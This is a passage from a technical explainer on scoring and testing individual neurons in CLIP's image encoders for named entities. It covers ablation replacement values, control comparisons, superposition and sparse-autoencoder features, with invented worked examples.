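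An effect on 2% of pictures is much broader than an effect on one entity. ImageNet has 1,000 categories with equal numbers of validation pictures, so 2% is equivalent to all the pictures in 20 categories. The neuron also still has an effect on the other 98%. The experiment shows only that this effect differs too little from its average to matter for ImageNet accuracy.

Gandelsman and colleagues also examined this sparsity by counting the neurons active on individual pictures. They counted a neuron in layer 9 as active if its effect was above the 98th percentile of its effects on ImageNet. Between 29 and 59 of the layer's 3,072 neurons were active on each of the pictures they show. These counts largely follow from the threshold, since 2% of 3,072 is about 61. More surprisingly, the word that best described each picture appeared in the descriptions of only one or two of its active neurons.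 If the same were true of people, a handful of neurons might carry most of the information about a name, but nobody has checked this.

### One direction for each neuron

A neuron in the ninth block of ViT-B/32 has three later attention layers, each with 12 heads. Its second-order effect is therefore a weighted sum of 36 fixed vectors, apart from the constants, and the weights change from picture to picture. In principle, the neuron could push the embedding in a different direction each time. Gandelsman and colleagues found that a single direction usually captures enough of the effect:

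$$\phi_n(I) \approx x_n(I)\,r_n + b_n$$

The direction $r_n$ is the first principal component of the neuron's largest effects, meaning the direction along which they vary most. The number $x_n(I)$ is how far the neuron pushes the embedding along $r_n$ on picture $I$, and $b_n$ is the neuron's average effect. When the researchers replaced a whole layer's actual effects with this approximation, accuracy fell negligibly for every layer.

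This result is weaker evidence for named entities. In layer 9, the main direction accounts for only 48.2% of the variation. Discarding the rest hardly matters for telling a sled from a syringe, but it might matter for telling Angela Merkel from Ursula von der Leyen, whose text vectors are probably much closer together. The direction is also computed from the images that produced the neuron's largest effects in a sample of about 5,000 ImageNet photographs. If a neuron acts most strongly on one politician's face and the sample contains no picture of her, $r_n$ will describe something else that the neuron does. A study of entities should therefore recompute the directions on a collection that includes many photographs of people.

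### Describing the direction in words

Because $r_n$ lies in the space that pictures and texts share, it can be approximated by a combination of text vectors:

$$r_n \approx \sum_{j=1}^{m} \gamma_j\, t_j$$

Gandelsman and colleagues chose the texts with orthogonal matching pursuit. This method picks the text whose vector best matches the direction, subtracts the part that text accounts for, and then picks the best match to what remains. It recalculates all the weights $\gamma_j$ after every step. A negative weight means that the neuron pushes the embedding away from the corresponding text.

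The researchers tried three pools of texts: the 10,000 most common English words, the 30,000 most common, and about 28,000 short picture descriptions that ChatGPT wrote for ImageNet's categories. They approximated each neuron's direction using between 4 and 128 texts, replaced the direction with the approximation, and measured accuracy. Descriptions worked better than single words when there were few texts, but the difference disappeared as the number of texts grew. With 128 texts, accuracy was close to the original.

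A short list of words is easier to read but leaves out part of what the neuron does. The first four words for neuron 2914 in layer 9 are "motorhome", "yacht", "cirrus" and "cabriolet", and the pictures it affects most strongly show both cars and boats. Neuron 4 is more coherent. Its words are "snowy", "frost", "closings" and "advent", and one of its descriptions is a picture with falling snowflakes.

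Place names do appear in such lists. For neuron 600, the leading words are "tents", "svalbard", "miles" and "mountainous" (with a negative weight). The neuron's descriptions from the other pool include sleeping bags, a camper towing bicycles and a dog with a weather-resistant coat, so it more likely responds to outdoor gear than to the Arctic islands of Svalbard. Matching pursuit can use any combination of words that rebuilds the direction, so a proper name can enter the list only because its vector supplies a missing component.

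### Scoring a neuron for one name

To score neurons for Merkel, a researcher doesn't need to wait for her name to turn up in a list. The dot product $r_n \cdot t_M$ shows how far the neuron's direction points towards her name. Combining it with the neuron's actual effect on a photograph gives an approximate contribution to the cosine:

$$\Delta_n(I) \approx \frac{\big(x_n(I)-\bar x_n\big)\,(r_n\cdot t_M)}{\lVert \hat z(I)\rVert}$$

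Here $\bar x_n$ is the average of $x_n$ over a comparison set of pictures. As an invented example, suppose that a neuron's contribution along its direction is 2.0 above average on a photograph of Merkel, that $r_n \cdot t_M$ is 0.05, and that the embedding has length 10. The neuron then adds 2.0 × 0.05 / 10 = 0.01 to the cosine, which adds 1 to the logit when the cosine is multiplied by 100.

As with other scores, the cosine with one name doesn't show how much the neuron favours that person over someone else. If the same direction has a dot product of 0.045 with von der Leyen's name, the neuron also adds 0.9 to her scaled logit, so Merkel's margin over her grows by only 0.1. Replacing $t_M$ in the formula with the difference between the two name vectors, $t_M - t_R$, gives the margin score.

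A neuron's contribution depends on how active it is on the image as well as on the dot product. A neuron can point towards Merkel's name but contribute little on a portrait of her because it is active mainly on pictures of the German parliament. The researcher must also keep track of whether $x_n$ is positive or negative, because $r_n$ and $-r_n$ describe the same line and so a principal component has no natural sign. Taking only the absolute value of $x_n$, as in the formula that Gandelsman and colleagues print, could turn evidence against a name into evidence for it.

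This score has two practical advantages over integrated gradients. It needs no gradients, because one pass of a photograph through the image encoder supplies all the activations and attention weights. The contributions of different neurons can also be added together. If ten neurons each add 0.1 to Merkel's scaled logit on a photograph, together they add 1.0, whereas the effects of removing ten neurons one at a time need not add up to the effect of removing all ten at once. However, the score counts only the route through later attention, so neurons that work mainly through other neurons will rank too low.

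### What happened with general categories

Gandelsman and colleagues projected neuron directions onto the names of general categories in two applications, and the results give some evidence that the projection finds relevant neurons. They did not compute such scores for named people or places.

In the first, they looked for neurons that influence the choice between two categories. They subtracted one category's text vector from the other's and took the 100 neurons in layers 8 to 10 whose directions had the largest absolute dot product with the difference. This is close to a margin score, but it leaves out the neurons' effects on particular pictures. They then collected the words from these neurons' descriptions that were most closely tied to the wrong category. A language model used the words to describe scenes that also contained the right category, and an image generator drew the scenes.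 If the neurons affect CLIP's choice, it should misclassify some of these pictures.

With the second-order method, an average of 22.7 out of 100 pictures of dogs meant to pass as deer fooled CLIP. The average was 0.3 with random neurons, 6.3 with the neurons' indirect effects, and 3.3 with words similar to the difference vector, chosen without using neurons. The second-order method's success rates for the other four pairs of categories were much lower, between 5.3% and 8.0%. Its 8.0% for birds and frogs was not clearly better than the 5.0% from similar words, because both varied so much between runs. For ships and trucks, it averaged 5.7%, while none of the three alternatives produced a successful picture.

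The second application used the neurons to outline objects. The researchers took the 200 neurons in layers 8 to 10 whose directions had the largest dot product with a category's name, again ignoring the sign, and averaged maps of where in the picture they were active. The maps assigned 78.1% of pixels correctly to object or background, compared with 76.5% for an earlier method based on attention heads. Neurons chosen only by their link to a word were thus active in the right part of the picture. But outlining an object is a much easier test than telling two politicians apart, because a map for Merkel would cover her face equally well if all 200 neurons responded to every face.

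### Neurons and attention heads in CLIP's ResNets

The same approach needs changes for CLIP's ResNets. Their blocks also add to a running sum, but a ReLU follows each addition, so the output is no longer a sum of contributions from all the layers. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (Bu and Gandelsman, 2025) avoids this problem by starting after the last ReLU, where the only remaining step is the attention pooling layer.

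A neuron in their study is a channel of the final convolutional block. They split its contribution further by attention head, of which their main model, RN50x16, has 48:

$$\hat z(I) = \sum_n \sum_h r^{n,h}(I), \qquad r^{n,h}(I) = \Big(\sum_{i} a_i^h(I)\,z_{i,n}(I)\Big)\,W^{n,h}$$

The value $z_{i,n}$ is neuron $n$'s activation at position $i$, including the positional embedding added by the pooling layer, and $a_i^h$ is head $h$'s attention weight there. The vector $W^{n,h}$ is the row of the head's weight matrix that belongs to neuron $n$. The sum also includes a token that holds the average of all the positions and serves as the class token. No MLP layers come later, so this formula misses fewer of the routes by which a neuron can affect the embedding than the formula for vision transformers does. Neurons can still influence the attention weights, which the formula treats as fixed.

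Bu and Gandelsman tested how many directions each part needs. They estimated the directions from 1,000 ImageNet pictures, replaced the actual contributions with approximations based on those directions, and measured accuracy on ImageNet. They repeated the test on the larger RN50x64.

| Contributions used | Accuracy of RN50x16 | Accuracy of RN50x64 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.7% | 73.9% |
| One direction per neuron-head pair | 70.7% | 73.9% |
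| One direction per neuron | 66.9% | 71.0% |
| Two directions per neuron | 69.0% | 72.8% |
| Three directions per neuron | 69.7% | 73.3% |
| Four directions per neuron | 70.0% | not reported |

The perfect result for pairs follows from the formula, in which the large bracket is a single number and $W^{n,h}$ is a fixed vector, so a pair can only move the embedding along one line. The comparison is also uneven, because 48 pairs give each neuron 48 directions rather than one. The results for whole neurons are more informative, because they show that different heads use the same neuron in somewhat different ways and that reducing it to one direction lowers accuracy by about three or four percentage points. An entity score based on one direction per neuron would therefore be less reliable in a ResNet than the results for vision transformers suggest.

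In a second experiment, Bu and Gandelsman measured how concentrated the contributions are. They ranked the pairs by the size of their largest contributions across ImageNet, kept the top 20%, and replaced the others with their averages. Accuracy fell by only about five percentage points. When they kept just the top 10%, accuracy was nearly 38 points higher with pairs than with whole neurons. But because they ranked the pairs by their contributions across ImageNet, a pair that matters only for photographs of one actor could easily be among the 80% they replaced without affecting the result.

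Some neuron-head pairs are more specific than the neuron alone. Neuron 624 of RN50x16 acts most strongly on pictures of butterflies, while its pair with head 21 acts most strongly on clothes with butterflies on them. For a person, a similar split might separate photographs of an actor from posters with his face. Such pairs are hard to find. The butterfly pair's direction was much closer to the text "butterfly" than to "butterfly clothing", so the researchers had to compare the top pictures, with help from ChatGPT. Many pairs still respond to unrelated things.

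The study includes another example of how proper names in descriptions can be misleading. The top pictures for neuron 2384 show internet routers, but the first word in its description is "kobe", which might suggest the Japanese city or the basketball player Kobe Bryant. When the researchers described the neuron's pair with head 35 instead, the first word was "routers", with more than twice the weight that "kobe" had for the whole neuron.

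Projecting pairs on words worked better for tracking a concept across many pictures. For a collection of car photographs, Bu and Gandelsman picked the five pairs closest to a word and compared the size of their contributions with the cars' properties. The correlation was 0.85 for "yellow" and 0.71 for "convertible". But outlining objects required far more pairs. Overlap with the true outlines, by the standard measure, was 20.0% with the 100 pairs closest to a category's name and 26.2% with the closest 20,000. Pairs only weakly linked to a word can evidently be useful in large numbers, so a short list of the best-scoring pairs may miss much of what CLIP uses.

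The pooling layer also attends extremely strongly to the last position, in the bottom right corner of the image. A neuron's activation there can contribute more to the embedding than a higher activation on someone's face. This is another reason not to judge a neuron's contribution by its activation map alone.

The person neurons that Goh's team found are channels in the last convolutional layer, the layer this decomposition applies to. A researcher could use the decomposition to measure how far the Donald Trump neuron moves the embedding towards his name on photographs of him and on photographs of Mike Pence, and which heads produce that movement. Bu and Gandelsman tested their method on general concepts and did not report scores for any named person.

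## How is a neuron score tested?

Researchers test whether the top-ranked neurons help CLIP recognise someone by changing those neurons' activations while CLIP processes a picture, then checking whether the name CLIP chooses changes as the scores predict. They also need comparisons, because changing enough neurons in a network will damage almost anything it does.

### Four ways to change the neurons

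Suppose a researcher has picked the 20 highest-scoring neurons in ViT-B/16 for Angela Merkel. The most common test is to ablate them on every token, then measure how often CLIP still picks Merkel's name and how far its score margin over the closest other names falls. A large drop shows that CLIP relies on these neurons. A small drop is harder to interpret, because other neurons may provide the same information.

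The opposite test keeps the 20 neurons and replaces the values of the others. If CLIP still recognises Merkel, the 20 neurons and the unchanged attention layers are enough. Replacing all 36,844 other neurons would probably break CLIP, since later neurons depend on what earlier ones compute, so it makes more sense to replace only the others in the same layers. The replacement value also affects how many neurons seem necessary. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) cut a language model down to the parts that one task needs, and had to keep more parts when it set the rest to zero than when it used averages.

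A third test amplifies the neurons. Doubling their activations should raise Merkel's margin on her own photographs, as it raised the probability of the right answer in BERT. Doubling does nothing to a neuron whose activation is zero, so on photographs of other people the researcher has to set the neurons to the values they take on Merkel. Setting them far outside that range is weak evidence of what they normally do. In an invented example, a neuron has an activation of 0.1 on Merkel and adds 0.2 to her margin per unit of activation, so it normally contributes only 0.02. Setting it to 50 would add about 10 and make CLIP identify almost any face as Merkel.

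The last test copies activations from one picture to another. The researcher runs CLIP on a photograph of Ursula von der Leyen but gives the 20 neurons the activations they had on a photograph of Merkel. Let $m$ be Merkel's margin over von der Leyen. The share of the difference between the two photographs that the copied activations account for is

$$R = \frac{m_{\text{after copying}} - m_{\text{von der Leyen}}}{m_{\text{Merkel}} - m_{\text{von der Leyen}}}$$

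With invented figures, for example, if the margin is 3.0 on Merkel's photograph, −2.5 on von der Leyen's, and −0.3 after copying values from Merkel to von der Leyen, then $R$ is 2.2 / 5.5, or 40%. Copying from von der Leyen to Merkel instead shows how much of the margin CLIP loses without Merkel's values.

Copying activations between photographs of two similar people is a demanding test because the neurons have to carry information that distinguishes them. But the patches need to line up, and patch 57 may show an eye in one photograph and a curtain in the other. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, describe the same difficulty with text, where copying works well mainly if the two prompts share almost all their words. For pictures, a researcher can copy only the class token's activations, which misses neurons that act through the patches, or use an edited photograph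 in which only the face differs. Copying activations between two photographs of von der Leyen also helps, because it shows how much the copying itself disturbs CLIP.

### What to put in a neuron's place

Ablating a neuron means replacing its activation with another value, and researchers have tried several. The table shows these values for an invented neuron whose activation is 4.0 on a photograph of Merkel. On ten photographs of other people, its activation is 0.1 for seven and 2.1 for three.

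| Replacement | How the researcher chooses it | Value for the invented neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Always 0 | 0 |
| Mean | Average over the comparison pictures | 0.7 |
| Peak | Most common value on those pictures | 0.1 |
| Resampled | Value on one of them, picked at random | 0.1 or 2.1 |
| Matched | Value on a copy of the photograph with another face | Depends on the copy |
| Optimal | Constant that changes the model's output least | Depends on the rest of the model |

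The peak value comes from *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024), which sorts a neuron's activations into narrow bins and uses the bin with the most activations. In the example, the peak is a normal value for the neuron, but the neuron never takes the mean value of 0.7 on the comparison pictures.

Zero is the simplest replacement value, but using it can impair recognition even when the neuron carries no information about who is in the picture. If a neuron adds roughly the same amount to the residual stream on every picture, later layers come to depend on that amount. Setting the neuron to zero then gives those layers a sum that did not occur in training.

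A version of this happens in CLIP's ViT-L. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) found that fewer than four values in its residual stream are far larger than the rest and stay almost the same from picture to picture. Setting the two largest to zero at layer 13 significantly lowered accuracy on ImageNet, while setting them to their averages made almost no difference. Zero is often less extreme for the activation of a single MLP neuron than for these residual-stream values. CLIP's nonlinear function never gives a value below about −0.16, so a neuron that is usually off is already close to zero. Setting a neuron to zero is riskiest when it is active on every picture.

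Resampling avoids unnatural values, and *The Hydra Effect* (2023) calls it probably the most principled option for that reason. To avoid them when replacing 20 neurons together, all the values must come from the same picture, since a combination of values from 20 pictures might never occur in a single one. Resampling averages the effects of many replacements, whereas using the mean averages the activations first. Suppose a later neuron responds only when the neuron in the table exceeds 1. The mean of 0.7 never triggers it, but three of the ten resampled values do.

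A natural value can still be misleading. Li and Janson distinguish two ways a replacement can do harm. It can remove information about the picture, which they call deletion, or add false information, which they call spoofing. If a researcher replaces a neuron's value with its value on a photograph of von der Leyen, Merkel's margin may fall because the replacement removed evidence for Merkel or because it added evidence for von der Leyen.

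To separate the two, Li and Janson searched for the constant replacement that changed a model's output least, and attributed any extra damage from other replacements to spoofing. They tested attention heads and whole MLP layers in the language model GPT-2 small, on a task where the model has to complete a sentence with the right one of two names. For the median component, the best constant did only 11.1% as much damage as zero, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as the mean. By this measure, nearly nine tenths of a typical component's apparent importance when set to zero came from the choice of zero. The share could be quite different for single neurons in CLIP.

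All of these replacements except zero and the matched value depend on the set of comparison pictures. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that the mean and resampling remove only information that varies across the set. If the set contains photographs of many people, the replaced neuron can still signal that there is a face, but not whose. If every photograph is of Merkel, the mean or the optimal constant would preserve the signal the researcher wants to remove.

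A sensible default is therefore to replace an entity neuron's activation with its average over photographs of comparable people, and to repeat the test with zero as a check. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) ran their experiments on language models with zero, then repeated them with averages and reached the same conclusions.

### Which comparisons to make

A drop in accuracy on photographs of Merkel after an ablation means little on its own. The researcher can compare it with the effect of ablating other neurons, or with the effect of the same ablation on other pictures.

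| Comparison | What a similar drop would suggest |
|---|---|
| 20 random neurons from the same layers | Removing any 20 neurons does this much damage |
| The 20 neurons most active on Merkel | The score is no better than ranking by activation |
| The top 20 neurons for another politician | CLIP uses neurons for Merkel that it also uses for politicians in general |
| The same 20 neurons, tested on other politicians | The neurons are not specific to Merkel |
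| The same 20 neurons, tested on dogs or bicycles | The ablation damages CLIP's vision in general |

All the test photographs must be new, because luck alone can produce high scores. If the scores were only normally distributed noise, the 20 highest of 36,864 would average about 3.5 standard deviations above zero.

Random neurons should come from the same layers as the neurons being tested, because some layers affect the embedding more than others. The test should also use many random draws, say 100, since one set of 20 might happen to include an important neuron. But a larger effect than random neurons doesn't show that the tested neurons are specific to one entity. In *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026), zeroing the four largest activations in ViT Tiny, a small vision transformer, cut accuracy from 71.88% to 59.38%. It also cut the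 share of predictions that survived deliberately misleading changes to the input from 39.84% to 21.88%, whereas zeroing random activations changed this share only slightly. These results show that the four activations matter to the model, but don't link them to a particular class.

Li and Subramani measured this problem directly in five language models on six tasks, including addition and multiple-choice science questions. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they scored the model's parts and kept the top 10%. The parts that were in the top 10% on at least half the examples formed the task's "circuit", which they ablated on 200 new examples. As a control, they ablated random sets with the same number of parts of each type.

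When the circuits were made up of attention heads and whole MLP layers, ablating them usually did more damage than ablating random sets. To see whether the damage was specific, the researchers measured the drop from ablating a task's own circuit and subtracted the average drop from ablating the other tasks' circuits. With scores based on integrated gradients, the difference was only 0.7 percentage points. Doing more damage than a random set was therefore poor evidence that a circuit was specific to its task.

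Circuits made of single MLP neurons were much more specific, which is encouraging for a search for entity neurons, but they were inconsistent. With the same kind of score, a median of only 3.9% of the neurons selected on one example belonged to the task's circuit, compared with 88.6% for heads and layers. The circuits also depended on the scoring method. Two methods applied to the same task found circuits that shared only 16% of their combined neurons. A study of Merkel neurons should report how often each neuron ranks at the top on separate photographs, and whether a second method also finds it.

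### A worked example

In a hypothetical experiment, ablating the top 20 neurons reduces CLIP's accuracy on new photographs of Merkel from 90% to 40%, and on photographs of other people from 88% to 80%. Ablating 20 random neurons from the same layers reduces accuracy on Merkel by one percentage point.

The loss for Merkel is 50 points, 49 more than with random neurons. Subtracting the loss for other people gives the entity-specific loss:

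$$(90 - 40) - (88 - 80) = 50 - 8 = 42 \text{ points}$$

If random ablation also reduces recognition of other people by one point, subtracting that point from both losses leaves the result at 42. So most of the loss is specific to Merkel and can't be a general effect of removing neurons.

The average loss for other people could still hide large losses for a few of them. If the experiment includes 50 others, an average loss of 8 points could mean a loss of 80 points for five people and none for the other 45. If those five are all German politicians, CLIP uses the neurons to recognise a small group and not Merkel alone. The researcher should report each person's loss separately.

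Accuracy can also exaggerate how much an ablation's effect differs between people, because it changes only when a wrong name scores higher than the right one. Suppose the ablation lowers everybody's margin by 1. If Merkel's margin was below 1 on many of her photographs and other people's margins were mostly above 2, accuracy would fall much more for her than for them. Measuring the margins would show that the ablation affected everyone equally.

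The experiment also can't rule out that the neurons respond to her usual settings instead of her face, unless some photographs have the face swapped. It doesn't show that the neurons store her identity, since they may pass on information computed in earlier layers. Perhaps only two of the 20 neurons matter. CLIP still names her correctly 40% of the time, so it must also have other ways to recognise her.

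The number of photographs also matters. With ten, the fall from 90% to 40% means that five photographs went from right to wrong, if none went the other way. If changes in both directions were equally likely, all five would go the same way 6.25% of the time, which just misses the usual 5% threshold. With 30 photographs, the same fall would mean 15 changes, which would all go the same way by chance about 0.006% of the time.

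### Masking neurons in an image encoder

The largest masking experiment on image encoders like CLIP's found no small set of essential neurons. *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, 2026) studied the vision-language models LLaVA-1.5, which uses a CLIP ViT-L/14, and InstructBLIP, which uses a larger encoder from EVA-CLIP, a later relative of CLIP.

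The researchers ranked neurons on 300 pictures from each of ten categories, such as dogs, apples and trains. For InstructBLIP, a neuron's score was the size of its activation multiplied by the size of the loss gradient, and for LLaVA it was the size of the activation alone. They then masked neurons in steps of 500, starting from the top of the ranking, and asked the model to describe 100 new pictures from each category.

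The researchers judged the descriptions by a CLIP score, which uses CLIP to compare a text with a picture. The intact models averaged between 28 and 33, depending on the category. The researchers counted a score of 22 or less as a failure of vision, since they consider scores from 15 to 22 typical of randomly paired pictures and texts. They also required the language to remain reasonably normal, which they checked with perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under the model.

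The number of masked neurons at which InstructBLIP's vision failed ranged from 20,000 (8.35% of the encoder) for dogs to 62,500 (26.09%) for apples. In LLaVA, the range was 17,500 to 30,000 neurons, or roughly 17% to 30%. Even 8.35% of ViT-B/16 would be about 3,100 neurons, far more than the handful that Dai and colleagues selected for each fact in BERT.

This doesn't necessarily mean that knowledge in an image encoder is spread over thousands of neurons, because the ranking may have missed the neurons that matter most. Both scores ignore signs, so a neuron that works against the right description can rank as high as one that supports it. A score of 22 also requires a severe failure, and a model could confuse similar things long before reaching it. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their sets may not be the smallest possible. They report random controls only for the language model, so it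 is unclear whether masking 20,000 random neurons in the encoder would have done as much damage. Since the targets were categories, and the researchers tested each set only on its own category, the experiment can't show whether masking neurons for dogs also impairs performance on cats, let alone whether masking neurons for one politician impairs performance on another.

Their results for LLaVA's language model show again that the random control is not enough. Masking just four units, all of them output dimensions of MLP layers, made the model produce meaningless text, while masking four random units had a negligible effect. The same four units caused this collapse for all ten categories, and even for prompts without a picture, so they are critical to the model in general and not specific to any category. The researchers nevertheless take the comparison with random units as confirmation that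 the four are "specific".

### Comparing scoring methods by ablation

Ablation can also show which of several scoring methods finds the most influential neurons. Yu and Ananiadou compared eight methods this way for language models in *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*. They used questions whose answers were languages, capitals, countries, colours, numbers or months, and kept those for which the right answer was among the model's top ten predictions. This left 1,350 sentences for GPT2-large and 3,141 for Llama-7B. For each sentence, they selected ten MLP neurons with each method, set those neurons' parameters to zero and ran the model again.

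Their own method scores a neuron by how much it raises the logarithm of the right word's probability. Let $v$ be the vector that the neuron adds to the residual stream, $x$ the vector it adds to, and $w$ the right word. The score is

$$\mathrm{Imp}(v) = \log p(w \mid x+v) - \log p(w \mid x)$$

Here $p$ is the probability the model would give if it computed its output directly from that vector. The table shows the average probability of the right word after removing the ten neurons, so lower numbers mean the method found more influential neurons.

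| Score used to choose the neurons | GPT2-large | Llama-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No neurons removed | 7.1% | 21.5% |
| Increase in log probability | 3.4% | 9.2% |
| Increase in probability | 3.7% | 10.0% |
| Log probability from the neuron's vector alone | 3.6% | 10.8% |
| Activation, divided by the word's rank for the neuron | 4.0% | 13.0% |
| The word's rank for the neuron | 5.8% | 18.1% |
| Length of the value vector | 7.1% | 21.3% |
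| Activation times length | 8.1% | 22.6% |
| Activation | 8.6% | 22.9% |

Removing the ten most active neurons slightly raised the probability of the right word, presumably because many of them supported competing words. The methods that take the right word into account did much better. This suggests that a score for CLIP's neurons should depend on the name as well as the picture, although that would need testing on CLIP. Yu and Ananiadou acknowledge that their comparison leaves out gradient and causal methods, so it doesn't show whether their score is better than integrated gradients.

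Their tests on other kinds of knowledge, which used attention heads instead of neurons, show that whether a head looks specific depends on which kinds of answer are compared. In Llama-7B, removing the top 1% of heads for one kind of answer lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 48.2% for that kind and 8.7% for unrelated kinds. But languages, capitals and countries were closely linked. Removing the heads for one of these lowered the probability for the other two by between 33% and 61%, about as much as for the kind the heads were chosen for. A researcher who compared capitals only with colours and months would have concluded that the heads were specific to capitals.

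Yu and Ananiadou also looked for "query neurons", which activate the neurons that raise the right word's probability, though query neurons may do little to raise it directly. Removing 1,000 query neurons from the shallower layers cut the probability by about 95% in both models, compared with 1.1% for random neurons. We can't tell from this comparison whether query neurons matter for a particular fact or for the model's processing in general.

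### When other neurons hide the effect

Ablation can also make an important neuron look useless if other neurons have the same effect. In an invented example, Merkel's margin on a photograph is 5, and three neurons each contribute 2. Removing one leaves a margin of 3, and removing two leaves 1, so CLIP still gives the right name. Removing all three brings the margin to −1 and changes the answer. A researcher who removed one neuron at a time and recorded only the chosen name would wrongly conclude that none of the three matters.

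In that example, the margin shows how much each neuron contributes, but it may not if later layers compensate when a neuron is removed. If they add back 1.5, for instance, removing the neuron lowers the margin by only 0.5. *The Hydra Effect* describes such self-repair in language models, and the experiments by Gandelsman and colleagues suggest that it also happens in CLIP.

A researcher can look for hidden effects by removing neurons in groups of increasing size and plotting the margin after each step. If the margin barely changes at first and then drops sharply, the early neurons probably had substitutes. The researcher can also measure the effect of removing a neuron from the intact model, repeat the test after removing random sets of its likely substitutes, and average the results. For example, if either of two neurons is enough to add 2 to the margin, removing the first has no effect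 while the second is intact, but lowers the margin by 2 once the second has been removed. The average effect is 1 for each neuron. To detect self-repair, the researcher can hold the later layers' activations at their original values and check whether removing a neuron then lowers the margin more.

Removing more neurons at once is more likely to disrupt CLIP in general. Each group ablation therefore needs a control that removes the same number of randomly chosen neurons, and a test of whether CLIP still recognises other people.

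### Testing a score without repeating it

Some scores are ablation results. If a researcher scores each neuron by how much Merkel's margin drops when its activation is set to zero, then zeroing the top neurons on the same photographs mostly repeats the original measurement. A large drop is almost guaranteed unless the neurons interact strongly. The same applies to integrated gradients for a single neuron with a baseline of zero, because they give exactly the same score as zeroing that neuron.

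Testing on new photographs shows whether a neuron's effect extends beyond the original pictures, but not whether the effect is related to recognition. A neuron that is equally active on every face could score highly because zeroing it disrupts later layers, which would happen on new photographs too. A better test uses an intervention that played no part in the scoring, such as copying in activations from a photograph with a different face. A neuron equally active on every face would then keep roughly its usual activation, and Merkel's margin would hardly change.

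The test should include neurons with middling and low scores as well as the top 20. A researcher could take 300 neurons from across the ranking, copy their activations one at a time, and calculate how well the scores predict the changes in the margin. Li and Janson's results for GPT-2 small suggest what to expect. They compared several kinds of ablation with replacing each component's activation by its value on a matched sentence with different names. The rank correlation with this replacement, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly, was 0.590 when activations were set to zero, 0.825 when they were set to their mean and 0.907 when they were set to the optimal constant. The ranking by zero ablation was therefore only a moderate guide to which components mattered when the names changed.

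## Is a single neuron the right unit?

A single neuron is probably not the right unit for most entities. Goh's team could not find a neuron for San Francisco, even though CLIP can often recognise the city, and they concluded that CLIP represents most people with combinations of neurons. A ranking of single neurons still returns a top neuron in such cases, but it doesn't show whether that neuron recognises the entity on its own or is only part of a combination that does.

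### Three ways to represent an entity

CLIP could represent an entity with one neuron, a small group of neurons, or a direction, meaning a weighted combination of many neurons' activations in which no single neuron matters much. These three options would lead to different ablation results and different amounts of overlap between the representations of different entities.

| CLIP uses | Ablating the top neuron | Ablating the top 20 | Top neurons of two similar people |
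|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron per entity | CLIP loses this person and keeps the others | Little further change | Different |
| A small group | The margin falls partway | CLIP loses this person, perhaps with a few similar people | Partly the same |
| A direction over many neurons | Almost no change | A modest drop, with similar drops for many people | Largely the same, with different weights |

The second and third columns can mislead if CLIP has redundant neurons. If 50 neurons all served the same function in recognising Angela Merkel, ablating 20 of them would change little, just as it would if CLIP represented her with a direction spread over thousands of neurons. The last column helps distinguish these cases, because 50 neurons dedicated to Merkel would not also rank at the top for Ursula von der Leyen.

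The right unit may also differ from one entity to the next. Trump appears in an enormous number of web captions, so a neuron dedicated to him may be worthwhile, while a regional politician may be represented by neurons that also respond to other things.

### How two neurons can encode three people

This kind of sharing is called superposition. A network represents more things than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. In an invented example, a model uses two neurons to recognise three people. It scores each name by a weighted sum of the two activations, with weights (1, 0) for Merkel, (0, 1) for Christine Lagarde and (0.6, 0.8) for von der Leyen.

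| Photograph of | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Merkel's score | Lagarde's score | Von der Leyen's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merkel | 5 | 0 | **5** | 0 | 3 |
| Lagarde | 0 | 5 | 0 | **5** | 4 |
| Von der Leyen | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | **5** |

The model identifies everyone correctly, although von der Leyen has no dedicated neuron. Both neurons are polysemantic, since each responds to two people.

Setting neuron 1 to zero reduces all the scores for Merkel's photograph to zero, so the model can no longer recognise her. It also changes von der Leyen's photograph to (0, 4), which gives Lagarde a score of 4 and von der Leyen 3.2, so the model misidentifies her as Lagarde. A researcher looking for von der Leyen's neuron would find that both neurons contribute to recognising her and that ablating either one also impairs recognition of someone else.

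Removing von der Leyen's direction works better than removing either neuron, because the direction is specific to her and the neurons are not. The researcher subtracts the part of each photograph's activations that lies along (0.6, 0.8). Von der Leyen's activations become (0, 0), and the model can no longer name her. Merkel's become (3.2, −2.4) and Lagarde's (−2.4, 1.8), and the model still names both correctly.

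Superposition can cause errors when two people appear together. A photograph of Merkel and Lagarde might produce activations of (5, 5), which give each of them a score of 5 but give von der Leyen, who isn't in the photograph, a score of 7. Superposition therefore works best for things that rarely occur together, as is the case for most pairs of named people.

This is a serious objection to knowledge neurons, because integrated gradients and ablation would measure both neurons' contributions accurately and still lead a researcher to the wrong unit. Neuron scores would still be useful, because they would correctly show that neuron 2 matters more than neuron 1 for von der Leyen, and a researcher could start from them to find the direction that represents her.

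### Scoring features instead of neurons

Researchers rarely know the directions in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that learns a long list of them by rewriting each activation vector $x$ as a sum of a few:

$$x = \sum_i a_i v_i + b + \varepsilon$$

Each $v_i$ is a direction, called a feature, and $a_i$ is its activation on this picture, which is zero for most features. The vector $b$ is constant, and $\varepsilon$ is the error, the part of $x$ that the features do not reproduce.

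*From What to How* applies this to the class token after the last block of CLIP's vision transformers. Its SAEs have 30,000 features, of which at most 64 are active on any picture. The score of feature $j$ for a text is roughly how much the cosine between picture and text would fall if the feature's activation were zero. The researchers estimate it as activation times gradient, $a_j\,\partial\cos/\partial a_j$. Only the final layer normalisation, the projection and the scaling to unit length come after this point, so they could work out the gradient by hand:

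$$R_j \approx a_j\,\frac{\lVert v_j-\bar v_j\rVert}{\lVert x-\bar x\rVert}\,\frac{\lVert \hat v_j\rVert}{\lVert \hat z\rVert}\,\Big(\cos(\hat v_j,t)-\cos(\hat v_j,\hat z)\cos(\hat z,t)\Big)$$

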